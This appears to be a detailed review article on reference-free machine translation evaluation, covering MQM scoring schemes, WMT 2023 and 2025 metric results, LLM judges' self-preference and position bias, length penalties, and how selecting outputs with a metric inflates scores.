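MQM ranks the passage with nine minor errors above the one with two major errors, while WMT's conversion reverses the order. WMT's formula also penalises long passages more, a weakness that ESA's human scores were meant to avoid. For example, a sentence with one major error scores 90, but a paragraph of ten such sentences scores 0.

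The definitions of severity matter as much as the weights. GEMBA-MQM and its successor add a third level, critical, for which the successor deducts 25 points. The GEMBA-MQM prompt defines major errors as those that disrupt the flow of the text and critical errors as those that prevent comprehension. "Sunday" does neither, since the sentence is fluent and easy to understand but false. WMT's definition of a major error explicitly includes incorrect information, while the CompactQE prompt classifies false information as a critical error. If an evaluator combined CompactQE's definition with the 25-point weight, the penalty for the wrong day would be five times as large as under MQM.

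### Scoring and correcting in one step

In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026) designed their prompt for open-weight models that can run on consumer graphics cards, so companies don't have to send confidential text to an outside service. They tested it with Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and EuroLLM, and with Google's Gemini 3 Flash for comparison.

The model receives the source and the output, along with three worked examples from other language pairs. It first gives a score from 1 to 100, or 0 if the translation is in the wrong language. Next it writes a corrected translation. Finally it lists the errors, each with a severity, a type, the faulty words, a suggested replacement and a short explanation. For the minister sentence, the list should contain one entry, which changes "Sunday" to "Monday".

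A program then removes errors that quote words that aren't in the output, and keeps only the most severe version of any error the model listed more than once. For Czech–German, this removed 50.4% of the 44,099 errors that Qwen3-VL listed, but only 6.9% of the 16,247 that Gemini listed. Guttmann and colleagues also tried dropping errors whose suggested replacement didn't appear in the corrected translation, but this helped little.

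The filtering doesn't change the score, because no formula connects the score to the errors. One worked example in the prompt has two major and two minor errors and a score of 82, whereas WMT's conversion would give 75. A language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so a score at the start can't depend on the errors listed after it. ESA annotators mark the errors first and then give a score. Guttmann and colleagues leave the relation between errors and scores to future research.

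The CompactQE paper also doesn't evaluate the corrected translations, and its prompt gives a poor example of them. In the German example, the "corrected" text still contains the English word "involvement" and incorrectly uses *mit Sie* instead of *mit Ihnen*. The corrections resemble post-edited references, but CompactQE doesn't compare the output with them to score it.

### What a reference adds to the source

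A translator normally works from the whole document, so a reference can contain information that a single source sentence lacks. *SLIDE* (Raunak, Post and Kocmi, 2023) gives the example "I need my hat. Where is it?" The German word for hat is masculine, so the second sentence should be *Wo ist er?* A QE metric that receives only "Where is it?" and this translation can't determine whether *er* is right, because other objects would require *sie* or *es*. A reference that contains *er* provides the missing information.

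SLIDE scores several sentences at once to supply the missing information. An evaluator chooses a window of w sentences and a stride of s, the number of sentences the window moves each time. For each window, the program joins the source sentences, joins their translations, and passes both to an unmodified QE model. It then averages the window scores. For a document of seven sentences, with w = 4 and s = 2, the windows cover sentences 1–4 and 3–6. The basic version leaves out the seventh sentence and skips any document with fewer than four.

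With six-sentence windows, CometKiwi ranked systems about as accurately as a reference-based version of COMET. Adding context didn't help COMET, perhaps because the reference already contained the same information. But the experiment measured only how well the metrics ranked whole systems, so it doesn't show that CometKiwi's gain came from cases like the hat. Also, the systems had translated each sentence without its context.

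The language model underneath CometKiwi accepts only 512 tokens, which limits the size of the window. With ten-sentence windows, 64.1% of the Chinese–English inputs were too long, and the model cut off the end. LLM judges can usually take in more text. GEMBA-MQM V2 includes the whole document in its prompt. CompactQE leaves the document out to save memory, so it can't detect errors that depend on another paragraph.

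Even the whole document may not be enough to score a translation. German has a formal and an informal word for "you", and the right choice can depend on what the client wants. For its 2026 contest, WMT gave participants the instructions for each translation, including the level of formality, and a screenshot or video for some passages. It also made evaluation in context a main focus.

Some ambiguities may remain even with all this material, as in the sentence about Ravi, Mohan and the rejected proposal. In such cases the reference shows only which reading the translator chose, so a QE metric doesn't need it.

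### What "reference-free" leaves in

References can influence a metric through its training even if the metric never receives one as input. MetricX-24 was trained on DA ratings that go back to 2015 and, for most of those years, include translations into English. WMT's raters judged such translations against a reference, as Agrawal and colleagues note for 2019. CometKiwi's training data comes from some of the same contests. If the references swayed those raters, both metrics could have learned the resulting preferences. Experiments by Fomicheva and Specia and by Ma and colleagues leave the strength of that effect uncertain.

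MetricX-24 is more directly connected to references. In its constructed examples, Juraska and colleagues gave every reference a penalty of 0, even when training the version that works only without references. That version was therefore trained to score human references as perfect translations, although Kim and colleagues' audit later found errors in many of them.

The MQM ratings depend on the annotator, though not on a reference. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), annotators reviewed and edited existing error marks, either their own or those of another person or program. This second pass improved the annotations, so a metric trained on first-pass ratings learns from marks that the annotators might have changed on review.

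An LLM judge's score depends on which model does the judging. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used GEMBA without a reference to look for errors in translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. GEMBA was the best reference-free signal in the study, but its performance varied with the strength of the scoring model.

The judge may also have seen the reference during training. Kocmi and Federmann warn that researchers should assume GPT-4's training data includes published test sets, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what it contains. WMT's test sets usually include references, so a judge could have learned from a reference that its prompt leaves out. Kocmi and Federmann add that a company can change or withdraw its model, which makes old scores impossible to reproduce. Open-weight models such as those in CompactQE avoid this second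 problem because anyone can keep a copy, but researchers can check whether the training data included the references only if the developers publish it.

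## Do scores made without a reference agree better with human judgement?

In WMT's contests, scores made without a reference have agreed better with human ratings in some tests and worse in others. In 2023, they did best for the one language pair with a poor reference. In 2025, language models prompted without a reference were among the best at ranking systems, but metrics that simply compare the output with a reference were better at ranking translations of the same passage. Giving the same model a reference often made little difference.

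### A poor reference in 2023

Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2023), in *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task*, compared 32 metrics with MQM ratings for three language pairs. Raters scored the English–German and Hebrew–English references above every system, but the Chinese–English reference ranked 12th of 16. The organisers checked the annotations and confirmed that this reference, written by a single translator, contained many errors.

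Three families of metrics allow a fairly direct comparison, because each had a version that used a reference and one that didn't. The table shows the Pearson correlation between each version's average scores for the systems and the raters' averages. This correlation is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

| Metric | Reference | English–German (good reference) | Hebrew–English (good reference) | Chinese–English (poor reference) |
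|---|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET | yes | 0.980 | 0.950 | 0.927 |
| xCOMET | no | 0.974 | 0.909 | 0.892 |
| MetricX-23 | yes | 0.977 | 0.910 | 0.873 |
| MetricX-23 | no | 0.969 | 0.858 | 0.859 |
| COMET | yes | 0.990 | 0.940 | 0.898 |
| CometKiwi | no | 0.946 | 0.860 | 0.963 |

With a good reference, the version of a metric that used it always agreed better with the raters. With the poor reference, CometKiwi agreed better with them than COMET did, but xCOMET and MetricX still did slightly better with the reference than without it. The xCOMET result fits Gain and colleagues' later finding that xCOMET gives the source much more weight than COMET does.

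For Chinese–English, the seven metrics with the highest correlations were all reference-free, led by GEMBA-MQM at 0.991. One of them, Cometoid, had learned from references indirectly, because its developers trained it to imitate COMET's scores. For Hebrew–English, the top four metrics all used a reference.

To test whether the reference was responsible, Freitag and colleagues built a new one from the translation with the lowest MQM penalty for each segment. Every reference-based metric then agreed better with the raters on Chinese–English, at both system and segment level. On English–German, the new reference hardly changed agreement at segment level, and at system level it improved agreement for some metrics and reduced it for others.

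This test is partly circular because it used the same ratings to choose the new reference and to judge the metrics. In 968 of the 1,177 Chinese–English passages, the new reference was one of the systems' outputs, so the output that raters liked best (or one that tied with it) matched the reference perfectly. But systems also supplied the new reference for 217 of the 460 English–German passages, and the metrics improved little there. The circularity therefore probably explains only part of the improvement for Chinese–English.

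The advantage of a good reference also depended on which human ratings were used. WMT had a separate set of ratings for eight translation directions, made by bilingual raters who judged each output against the source on a scale from 0 to 100. COMET, which uses a reference, put 89.0% of 793 system pairs in the same order as these raters, and CometKiwi, which doesn't, 88.7%. xCOMET scored 87.0% with a reference and 87.1% without, and MetricX 86.3% with and 87.0% without. GEMBA-MQM, which had no reference, scored highest, at 89.9%.

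### How the 2025 contest chose its texts

The 2025 contest covered 16 language pairs and 48 evaluators, including 12 language models that the organisers prompted themselves. According to Lavie and colleagues, the organisers deliberately made the test hard by selecting source texts that a program estimated would be more difficult to translate. The passages were also longer than in most earlier contests.

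Human raters then judged only half of the passages. To avoid paying for ratings of near-identical translations, the organisers used chrF to measure how much the systems' outputs differed, and kept the half with the largest differences. The results therefore apply to difficult texts that systems translate differently. This selection could also have helped chrF and similar metrics by removing passages where their scores would have been nearly the same for every system, though Lavie and colleagues don't discuss this.

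Professional translators made references from scratch for 14 of the language pairs. The other two had none during the translation contest, because the organisers deliberately left English–Italian without one and the English–Maasai references weren't ready in time. Most translations received two independent human ratings, but the second set arrived too late for a full analysis, so the main results use the first.

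The organisers also entered two metrics that lacked essential information. Sentinel-src predicts a translation's quality using only the source, and Sentinel-cand using only the translation. If either did well, that would suggest a flaw in the test.

### The best evaluators for systems and for passages

The table shows average agreement with the raters for selected evaluators. "Systems" is soft pairwise accuracy, for which 0.5 is a poor result, and "passages" is segment-level accuracy with calibrated ties. TASER is the judge built on OpenAI's o3. YiSi-1 compares embeddings, as BERTScore does, but gives rarer words more weight.

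| Evaluator | Uses a reference | Systems, 14 pairs with references | Passages, 14 pairs with references | Systems, 2 pairs without | Passages, 2 pairs without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.725 | 0.496 |
| TASER-Ref | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 | 0.738 | 0.528 |
| TASER-No-Ref | no | 0.833 | 0.499 | 0.710 | 0.493 |
| Claude 4 | no | 0.833 | 0.352 | 0.729 | 0.419 |
| GEMBA-MQM V2 | no | 0.811 | 0.533 | 0.764 | 0.512 |
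| YiSi-1 | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 | – | – |
| chrF | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 | – | – |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.770 | 0.553 | – | – |
| MetricX-25-Ref | yes | 0.727 | 0.539 | – | – |
| COMET | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 | – | – |
| MetricX-25-QE | no | 0.681 | 0.524 | 0.594 | 0.514 |
| Sentinel-cand | no | 0.572 | 0.494 | 0.593 | 0.492 |
| CometKiwi | no | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.485 |
| Sentinel-src | no | 0.509 | 0.193 | 0.501 | 0.333 |

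Six of the seven evaluators that were best at ranking systems did not use a reference, but the ten best at segment level all did. The best reference-free evaluator at segment level was GEMBA-MQM V2, which scored 2.5 points below YiSi-1.

In all four columns, CometKiwi, a QE metric that uses the source and the output, agreed less with the raters than Sentinel-cand, which uses only the output. Long passages may be one reason, because CometKiwi has to fit both the source and the output into its 512-token limit.

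Lavie and colleagues found the segment-level result surprising, because chrF had ranked 29th of 32 overall in 2023. The possible causes they suggest include harder and longer passages, fewer passages per language pair, and a wider range of languages and translation quality. They also recalculated the system-level results with plain pairwise accuracy in case their choice of measure had favoured the older metrics, but the ranking barely changed. They conclude that the reversal needs further analysis.

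### Ties and the language models' low scores

Part of the gap between language models and older metrics at segment level probably comes from ties. Sentinel-src doesn't use the translations as input, so it gives every translation of a passage the same score. It is right about a pair only when the human rater also scored the two translations equally. Its accuracy is 0.193, so raters scored about 19% of pairs as ties.

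An evaluator that ordered translations at random, without any ties, would get about half of the remaining 81% right, for an accuracy of about 0.40. Claude 4's accuracy was 0.352, DeepSeek-V3's was 0.368 and Command A's was 0.382, although all three were among the better evaluators of systems. They probably fell below 0.40 because they gave the same score to many translations that the raters distinguished, not because they are worse than chance at comparing translations. GPT-4 also gave many identical scores in Kocmi and Federmann's test, where it scored most passages 95.

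Calibration can't correct this, because it can add ties but can't separate two translations with the same score. Suppose a rater scores three translations 90, 80 and 50, and a judge scores them 85, 85 and 60. The judge doesn't reverse the order of any pair, but it gets only two of the three pairs right because it ties the first two translations.

GEMBA-MQM V2 averages several sets of error marks, which produces finer scores. It reached 0.533 using GPT-4.1-mini, while the larger GPT-4.1 scored 0.489 with one general prompt. The prompts also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of finer scores. Ties also can't explain why chrF did better than COMET and MetricX, because those two rarely give two translations the same score.

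### What the reference itself adds

Giving one language model different inputs, as Xu Huang and colleagues did with GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2024, reveals more about the value of a reference than comparing chrF with Claude 4. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the reference because the two differ in so many other ways.

The two versions of TASER are a newer comparison, using a much stronger model. The version with a reference was 0.013 better at ranking systems and 0.050 better on passages. But it was also better, by 0.028 and 0.035, on the two language pairs that had no references. Its developers submitted scores for those pairs even though it was registered as a reference-based metric. The two versions must therefore have differed in some other way, or varied by chance between runs, so the reference can't account for the whole lead.

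The comparison also depends on which translation systems it includes, because developers had trained some, such as Shy-hunyuan-MT, to score well on particular metrics. Lavie and colleagues repeated the system-level analysis using only systems unlikely to have been trained this way, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

| Evaluator | Reference | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned to metrics |
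|---|---|---|---|
| TASER | yes | 0.846 | 0.840 |
| TASER | no | 0.833 | 0.836 |
| MetricX-25 | yes | 0.727 | 0.749 |
| MetricX-25 | no | 0.681 | 0.747 |
| COMET | yes | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| CometKiwi | no | 0.526 | 0.551 |

The advantage MetricX gained from using the reference fell from 0.046 to 0.002, and TASER's fell from 0.013 to 0.004. For these evaluators, the reference hardly improved the ranking of the remaining systems. The reference may have protected MetricX against tuned systems, since an output that exploits a metric's weaknesses still has to resemble the reference to some extent.

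COMET and CometKiwi don't follow this pattern. COMET gained more than CometKiwi when the tuned systems were removed, which widened its lead from 0.183 to 0.219. However, they are built on different language models and read their inputs differently, so the reference is not the only difference between them.

Tuned systems also explain much of COMET's poor result. When all systems were included, BLEU ranked them better than COMET did (0.770 to 0.709). Without the tuned systems, the two metrics were level (0.769 and 0.770). Removing the tuned systems may have affected these figures in other ways, such as by changing the range of quality.

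### Good and poor references in 2025

To test whether poor references made the metrics less accurate, Lavie and colleagues measured how much each evaluator's system-level agreement with human judgement changed between two groups of language pairs. In one group, raters had placed the human reference alone in the top cluster. In the other (English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German), it ranked around tenth or lower.

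| Evaluator | Uses a reference | Change from good to poor references |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | yes | −0.163 |
| chrF | yes | −0.152 |
| BLEU | yes | −0.151 |
| BERTScore | yes | −0.148 |
| COMET | yes | −0.043 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.030 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | no | +0.178 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | +0.199 |
| Command R7B | no | +0.201 |

The ten evaluators that gained most were all reference-free. Reference quality can't affect an evaluator that never receives a reference, so their gains must come from other differences between the groups. The pairs with good references included translation into Estonian, Icelandic and Egyptian Arabic, while the other group used Russian, Chinese and German. Small language models usually perform better in the second group's languages, which would explain their large gains.

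The reference-free evaluators can therefore serve as a rough control. None of them lost more than 0.036, while YiSi-1, BERTScore and the metrics that count words or characters lost between 0.143 and 0.163. This is good evidence that poor references hurt these simpler metrics, although the change of languages makes the size of the effect uncertain. COMET lost 0.043, close to the range of the reference-free evaluators, so the comparison gives little evidence that poor references hurt it.

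### When the output is in the wrong language

References can also help an evaluator recognise the language or script that the client wanted. In 2025, besides the problem with Egyptian Arabic, some systems wrote Serbian in Latin instead of Cyrillic script. Lavie and colleagues tested whether evaluators could detect translations with an ESA score below 10, which they called catastrophic.

For each evaluator, they chose the score threshold that gave the best F1. F1 combines the share of flagged translations that are catastrophic with the share of catastrophic translations that the evaluator flags. The second human rater's scores gave an F1 of 98% for Egyptian Arabic. The best automatic evaluators reached 84%, and TASER without a reference reached 76%.

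Even 76% sounds respectable, but Sentinel-src got the same result without reading any translations. When most translations are catastrophic, an evaluator can get a high F1 by flagging all of them. If a share p of the translations is catastrophic, flagging everything gives

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

An F1 of 76% corresponds to a p of about 61%, so TASER without a reference may have detected nothing useful here.

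Adding a reference raised TASER's F1 from 23% to 56% for Serbian and from 36% to 50% for Bhojpuri, but barely helped with Egyptian Arabic, where F1 rose to 77%. MetricX hardly benefited from the reference, scoring 51% for Serbian with and without it. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 detected catastrophic Serbian translations better than either TASER or MetricX, at 74% and 73%, without a reference. A strong model can therefore detect such failures from the source and output, but the second human rater still did better, at 86%.

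### Compact models in 2026

Machine Translate's programme page for the October 2026 conference, *WMT26*, lists the organisers' findings on evaluators under the title "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". Guttmann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with CompactQE, finding that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters agreed more closely with human ratings at the system level than conventional neural metrics did.

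These findings matter for the cost and privacy of evaluation, but they don't show whether references help, because a compact model can run with or without them. WMT planned to use 21 language pairs and to analyse separately the only pair without references, Czech–Ukrainian. It expected some evaluators to be unable to score that pair.

### Why a higher average doesn't rule out bias

Suppose the raters rank 20 systems, which makes 190 pairs. Metric A puts the 11th-best system first but otherwise agrees with the raters. It gets 10 pairs wrong, for an accuracy of almost 95%. Metric B gets 20 pairs wrong, all of them between systems of similar quality, for an accuracy of just over 89%.

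Metric A would rank first on average accuracy, but it correctly judges only nine of the 19 comparisons that involve the overrated system. These errors don't matter to someone comparing two other systems, but they would give the wrong answer to a developer deciding whether to replace a better system with the overrated one. In the model of bias and noise, Metric A has a large system-specific term for one system, and averaging over all pairs hides it.

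Prism-src, the metric based on a translation model's probabilities, shows that an overall figure can mislead. For English–German in 2023, its segment-level Pearson correlation with the raters was 0.425, close to COMET's 0.432 and well above BLEU's 0.192. But its system-level correlation was −0.327, so it tended to rank worse systems higher.

This is possible because Freitag and colleagues calculated the segment-level correlation over all systems and passages together. A metric can do well on that measure by giving every system low scores on passages that are hard to translate. When the organisers compared only translations of the same passage, Prism-src got 0.426, barely better than the 0.409 of a metric that drew random scores around an arbitrary average for each system. WMT's 2025 segment-level results also compare only translations of the same passage, which prevents this problem, but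 they are still averages over all the systems.

Very high system-level agreement with the raters doesn't guarantee that a metric treats all systems equally either. GEMBA-MQM had the highest correlation with the raters for Chinese–English in 2023, yet von Däniken and colleagues found that it treated the systems unequally. They measured a spread of 1.58 MQM points, which is larger than the 1.30 points between the systems the raters ranked first and fifth, though part of the spread comes from their method.

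## What biases do reference-free scores have of their own?

A reference-free metric can still favour outputs that resemble some other text. Metrics built on a translation model favour what that model would write, and LLM judges tend to overrate their own translations. Reference-free metrics also predict more errors in longer passages, even when those passages have no errors. A system that uses a metric to choose its output can benefit from that metric's mistakes. A reference would reduce most of these biases but usually wouldn't eliminate them.

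### A metric that can translate

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that every reference-free metric is also a translation system. A translation system gives a score to each possible output y for a source x, then searches for the output with the highest score. A reference-free metric M scores the same two texts, so it defines a translator g:

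g(x) = the output y for which M(x, y) is highest

By definition, no system can score higher on M than g. If g translates a passage badly, a system that translates it well will still score no higher, and usually lower. A reference-based metric doesn't define a translator in this way, because a system has no reference when it translates.

Nobody can check every possible output to find the one a metric scores highest, but Deutsch and colleagues found that simple searches came close enough. For Prism-src, which scores an output by its probability under a translation model, they used that model to generate translations. For COMET-QE, a version of COMET that doesn't use a reference, they took several candidate translations from Facebook's 2019 system and kept the one COMET-QE scored highest. In German–English, the translations chosen this way had an average COMET-QE score of 0.478, compared with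 0.347 for the best entry in that year's WMT contest.

High scores didn't always mean good translations. One German sentence describes a man who isn't ill but has *einen mächtigen Kater*. *Kater* can mean a hangover or a tomcat, and Prism's model produced "he has only one powerful cat". Prism-src scored this mistranslation at −0.4 and the human translation, which used "quite a hangover", at −1.6. The scores are average log-probabilities, so the model gave the tokens of its own mistranslation a typical probability of 0.67, compared with 0.20 for those of the correct translation.

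Prism-src also underrated human translations as a whole. In German–English, only one system in the 2019 contest scored lower than the human reference. Toral's translators ranked that reference about level with Facebook's system, so it wasn't especially good, but its quality can't explain why nearly every system scored higher. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that Prism's model and the contest systems translate similarly because they were trained on similar data. COMET-QE underrated human translations less, perhaps because it was trained on human ratings, including some of human translations.

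Training on ratings doesn't always help, though. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites later evidence that metrics trained mainly on machine translations often score human translations lower, because the metrics don't capture their more varied vocabulary and sentence structure.

Deutsch and colleagues had no human ratings for the translations they found by searching, and used reference-based metrics instead. One of these, BLEURT, gave the Prism model's translations only average scores. Reference bias could have contributed to that result, but it doesn't explain the "powerful cat" mistranslation.

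In their last experiment, Deutsch and colleagues used the translations from the searches as pseudo-references. They scored the contest systems against these with BERTScore, then compared the results with the reference-free metrics' scores. The correlation averaged 0.95 for Prism-src and 0.92 for COMET-QE. Using either metric was therefore roughly equivalent to comparing each output with a machine-written reference. They recommend using reference-free metrics to diagnose a system's behaviour, but not to measure progress.

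The high correlations don't prove that the metrics were unfair. If M were perfect, g would be a perfect translator, and better systems would tend to write translations more like g's. A human rater who judges outputs against the source also defines a translator in this sense. A metric is unfair only if resemblance to g raises a system's score by more than the system's quality justifies. That excess would be part of the system-specific term b in the earlier model.

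### Does resemblance change the ranking?

Agrawal and colleagues had tested this a year earlier, using a larger version of Prism's model with 1.8 billion parameters. For each language pair they examined, they used BLEU to find the contest systems whose output was most and least like the model's own translations. If the model favored output like its own, it should rank the most similar system higher than human raters did and the least similar one lower. It ranked some systems of each kind too high and others too low, so Agrawal and colleagues found no evidence of a strong bias.

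The test covered only two systems per language pair, so it could have missed a moderate bias. For most language pairs, the scoring model's translations were also less similar to the contest systems' outputs than those outputs were to each other, possibly because the model had trained on so many languages. We can therefore infer little from the result about models that score the output of closely related models, which is common now that the same language models both translate and judge.

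For English–German, Agrawal and colleagues also used a model similar to the contest's winning system as the metric. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.913, compared with 0.730 for the model of Prism's original size. But a bias towards similar systems might have raised this correlation, because the system it favoured was the best.

Human raters found a statistically significant difference between the two systems in 885 pairs. The 1.8-billion-parameter model scored the better system significantly higher in 88% of these pairs, and BLEU did so in 87%. The model scored the worse system significantly higher in 61 pairs, compared with 37 for BLEU. The difference in scores was not significant in 46 pairs for the model and 80 for BLEU.

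Deutsch and colleagues address the apparent conflict with their own findings by maintaining that the bias exists, and that Agrawal and colleagues found no evidence that it harmed the rankings. Both results are possible if the systems that most resembled the scoring model in 2019 also tended to be good. That may change as other systems improve. Deutsch and colleagues predict that a metric will give misleading scores to systems that translate better than its own model. By 2023, Prism-src tended to rank worse English–German systems above better ones.

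A reference would reduce this bias by replacing the model's preferred translation with a person's, but it would introduce reference bias, because the metric would then favour outputs that resemble the reference. Using a reference is worthwhile when the person translates better than the model, but less so when the systems being evaluated are better than the reference, as raters found for many language pairs in 2024 and 2025.

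### Judges that score their own translations

A language model that scores its own translations highly may be biased, or it may translate well. *Beyond the Surface*, a 2025 paper on self-preference in LLM judges, recommends comparing a judge's scores for its own outputs with independent, trusted judgements of the same outputs. Comparing those scores only with the judge's scores for other models' outputs would confuse self-preference with quality.

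Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, used other models as the standard. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 translate the same texts and then score all three sets of translations without references. They converted the scores to ranks, with 1 as the best, and defined

self-bias = (average rank a model gives itself) − (average rank the other two give it)

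The table shows average ranks for translations into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. A negative value means the model ranks itself better than the other models rank it. In this experiment, the judge also wrote the source texts.

| Translations by | Gemini as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

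Each model ranked itself first. Claude gave its own translations an average rank of 1.12, while the other two models gave them 1.67, so its self-bias was −0.55. GPT-4.1's was −0.29 and Gemini's was −0.26.

The source texts contributed to this. When the reference-free version of MetricX-24 scored the translations instead, each model still did better on source texts it had written itself, with self-biases of −0.24 for GPT-4.1, −0.12 for Gemini and −0.09 for Claude. Xu and colleagues suggest that models write in narrow, repetitive ways in languages they know poorly, and that each model is best at translating text written in its own way. Over a fifth of Gemini's source texts repeated the same phrases many times. Generating test sets this way is tempting when evaluation needs no references, because nobody has to translate the texts.

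Xu and colleagues switched to human-written source texts to isolate the bias that came from judging. Self-bias for translations into English was −0.30 for Gemini, −0.44 for GPT-4.1 and −0.30 for Claude. For translations out of English, it was small and inconsistent in sign, at −0.11, 0.05 and 0.10 respectively.

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to judges recognising their own style more easily in the first case. A simpler explanation is that a model which misinterprets a Bemba word when translating will probably misinterpret it again when judging, and so accept its own mistake and mark down a correct translation. This would be less likely with an English source, which the judge can interpret well. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because it compares each judge with other models rather than with people who know Bemba. A correct English reference would reveal a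 misinterpreted word, much as an answer key helps a judge that can't work out the answer, but it might do little about a preference for a familiar style.

In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared language model judges with human annotators. Both saw two Chinese translations of an English or Russian sentence and chose the better one for faithfulness, fluency and style. GPT-4o judged translations by an earlier version of itself, and Qwen2.5 judged translations by Qwen2. Both models favoured translations from their own series more than the human annotators did, on every criterion and in both language pairs. Self-preference therefore isn't confined to languages that the judge knows poorly, at least for these older models.

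The order of the translations also affected the judges. In English–Chinese, the seven models that Gao and colleagues tested changed about a third of their choices when the two translations swapped places. Judges that score one translation at a time don't have this problem.

Self-preference was much smaller in *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark in which models translate English sentences into another language and back, and judge models compare the result with the original. Judges scored their own translations only 0.035 points higher on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.056). Most of the wider preference for models from the judge's own company came from one judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

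The English original serves as a reference here, since it has the right meaning and is in the same language as the text the judge scores. This suggests that a reference can reduce self-preference. But the size of the reduction is unknown, because neither Xu and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues gave their judges a reference, and *M-GATE* (2026) also used different judges, languages and scoring scales from those two studies.

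### Longer passages and lower scores

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reference-free metrics penalise length. They used the post-edited human translations from WMT24++, in ten languages, and treated them as free of errors. From each document they took the first segment, then the first two, and so on up to five. Since the longer passages would also be free of errors, their scores should have stayed the same, but every metric's scores fell as the passages got longer, in all ten languages.

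In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared shorter and longer translations of the same source. A language model paraphrased human translations, and professional annotators checked the pairs without knowing which version was meant to be shorter. This left 1,759 pairs that two annotators had independently judged equal in quality. An unbiased metric should prefer the shorter version half the time.

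The table combines the two experiments. In AutoMQM, a language model lists MQM errors. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Metric | Fall in score from one segment to five | Shorter version preferred, from English | Shorter version preferred, into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24, without reference | 4.0–8.0 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 1.5–5.6 | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET | – | 52.4% | 53.5% |
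| AutoMQM with Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5–9.3 | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| AutoMQM with Qwen3 8B | 5.4–13.5 | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| AutoMQM with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8–8.6 | – | – |
| AutoMQM with Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 40.6% | 42.2% |

On this scale, a minor MQM error lowers the score by 4 points, so MetricX-24 deducted the equivalent of one or two minor errors that weren't there. Uncertainty could explain part of this. Suppose a metric can't reliably identify perfect segments, so it predicts 0.3 minor errors for each segment. It will predict 0.3 errors for a one-segment text and 1.5 for a five-segment text, so the longer text will score 4.8 points lower. Zhang and colleagues accept that a small drop for longer texts might be reasonable, but they consider the actual drops too large, especially the 13.5 points for Qwen3.

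This penalty has little effect on rankings when all systems translate the same passages, because it lowers every system's score by a similar amount. It matters more when developers filter training data with a fixed threshold, because the filter will discard long passages that are as good as the short ones it keeps.

A preference for shorter or longer translations of the same passage can change a ranking, because some systems write more concisely than others. With about 900 pairs in each direction, chance would move the averages by around 1.7 percentage points. The clearest preferences are therefore for shorter translations from English by MetricX-24, shorter translations into English by CometKiwi, and longer translations in both directions by Gemini. For some languages, CometKiwi's preference grew with the difference in length. In Japanese–English, it favored the shorter version in 61% of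 pairs that differed by up to 20 tokens, and in all ten pairs that differed by more than 60.

Zhang and colleagues attribute MetricX-24's penalty on longer passages to its training data, in which long passages rarely have a perfect score. The metric could therefore learn that length predicts errors. Larger versions of the model were no less biased towards shorter translations. For translations from English, the smallest version preferred the shorter one 51.6% of the time and the largest 54.7%.

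They then trained a version to predict error density, which is the MQM penalty divided by the length of the passage. A penalty of 1 in 20 tokens and a penalty of 5 in 100 tokens both have a density of 0.05, so long passages no longer look worse just because they contain more errors in total. To score a new passage, the program multiplies the predicted density by the length. This reduced the penalty for passages of more than three segments, and the metric's agreement with human raters stayed within 1.5 points of the original's.

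Adding a reference also reduced the length penalty in versions of MetricX-24, but didn't eliminate it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because a reference indicates how long a good translation should be.

### Choosing outputs with the metric that scores them

A system can generate several translations of each passage, score them with a metric and submit the one that scores highest. This usually improves the output, but it also selects translations that the metric overrates. If the same metric then ranks the systems, it will exaggerate the improvement.

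Suppose the quality of system A's candidates has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 3. The metric's score for a candidate is its quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 4. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the scores have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations, or 7.7 points, above the mean.

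The chosen translation is only 2.8 points better than average, because quality accounts for 9/25 of the variance in the scores. The other 4.9 points of that gain are the metric's error. System B produces one translation of each passage, with an average quality of 84. The last column of the table shows a second metric, whose errors are as large as the first metric's and have a correlation of 0.5 with them.

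| System | True quality | Metric that A used | Metric with unrelated errors | Metric with partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one candidate | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| A, best of ten | 82.8 | 87.7 | 82.8 | 85.2 |
| B | 84.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 |

B is still the better system, but the metric that A used for selection puts A 3.7 points ahead. The second metric also wrongly ranks A first, even though A never used it. In practice, metrics are likely to share some errors, because many were trained on the same WMT ratings. A larger test set wouldn't help, because the selection inflates A's average score.

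Training can have the same effect. If developers use a metric as a reward or to select training data, the model learns to write the kind of translation that the metric overrates. The model can then get inflated scores without generating extra candidates.

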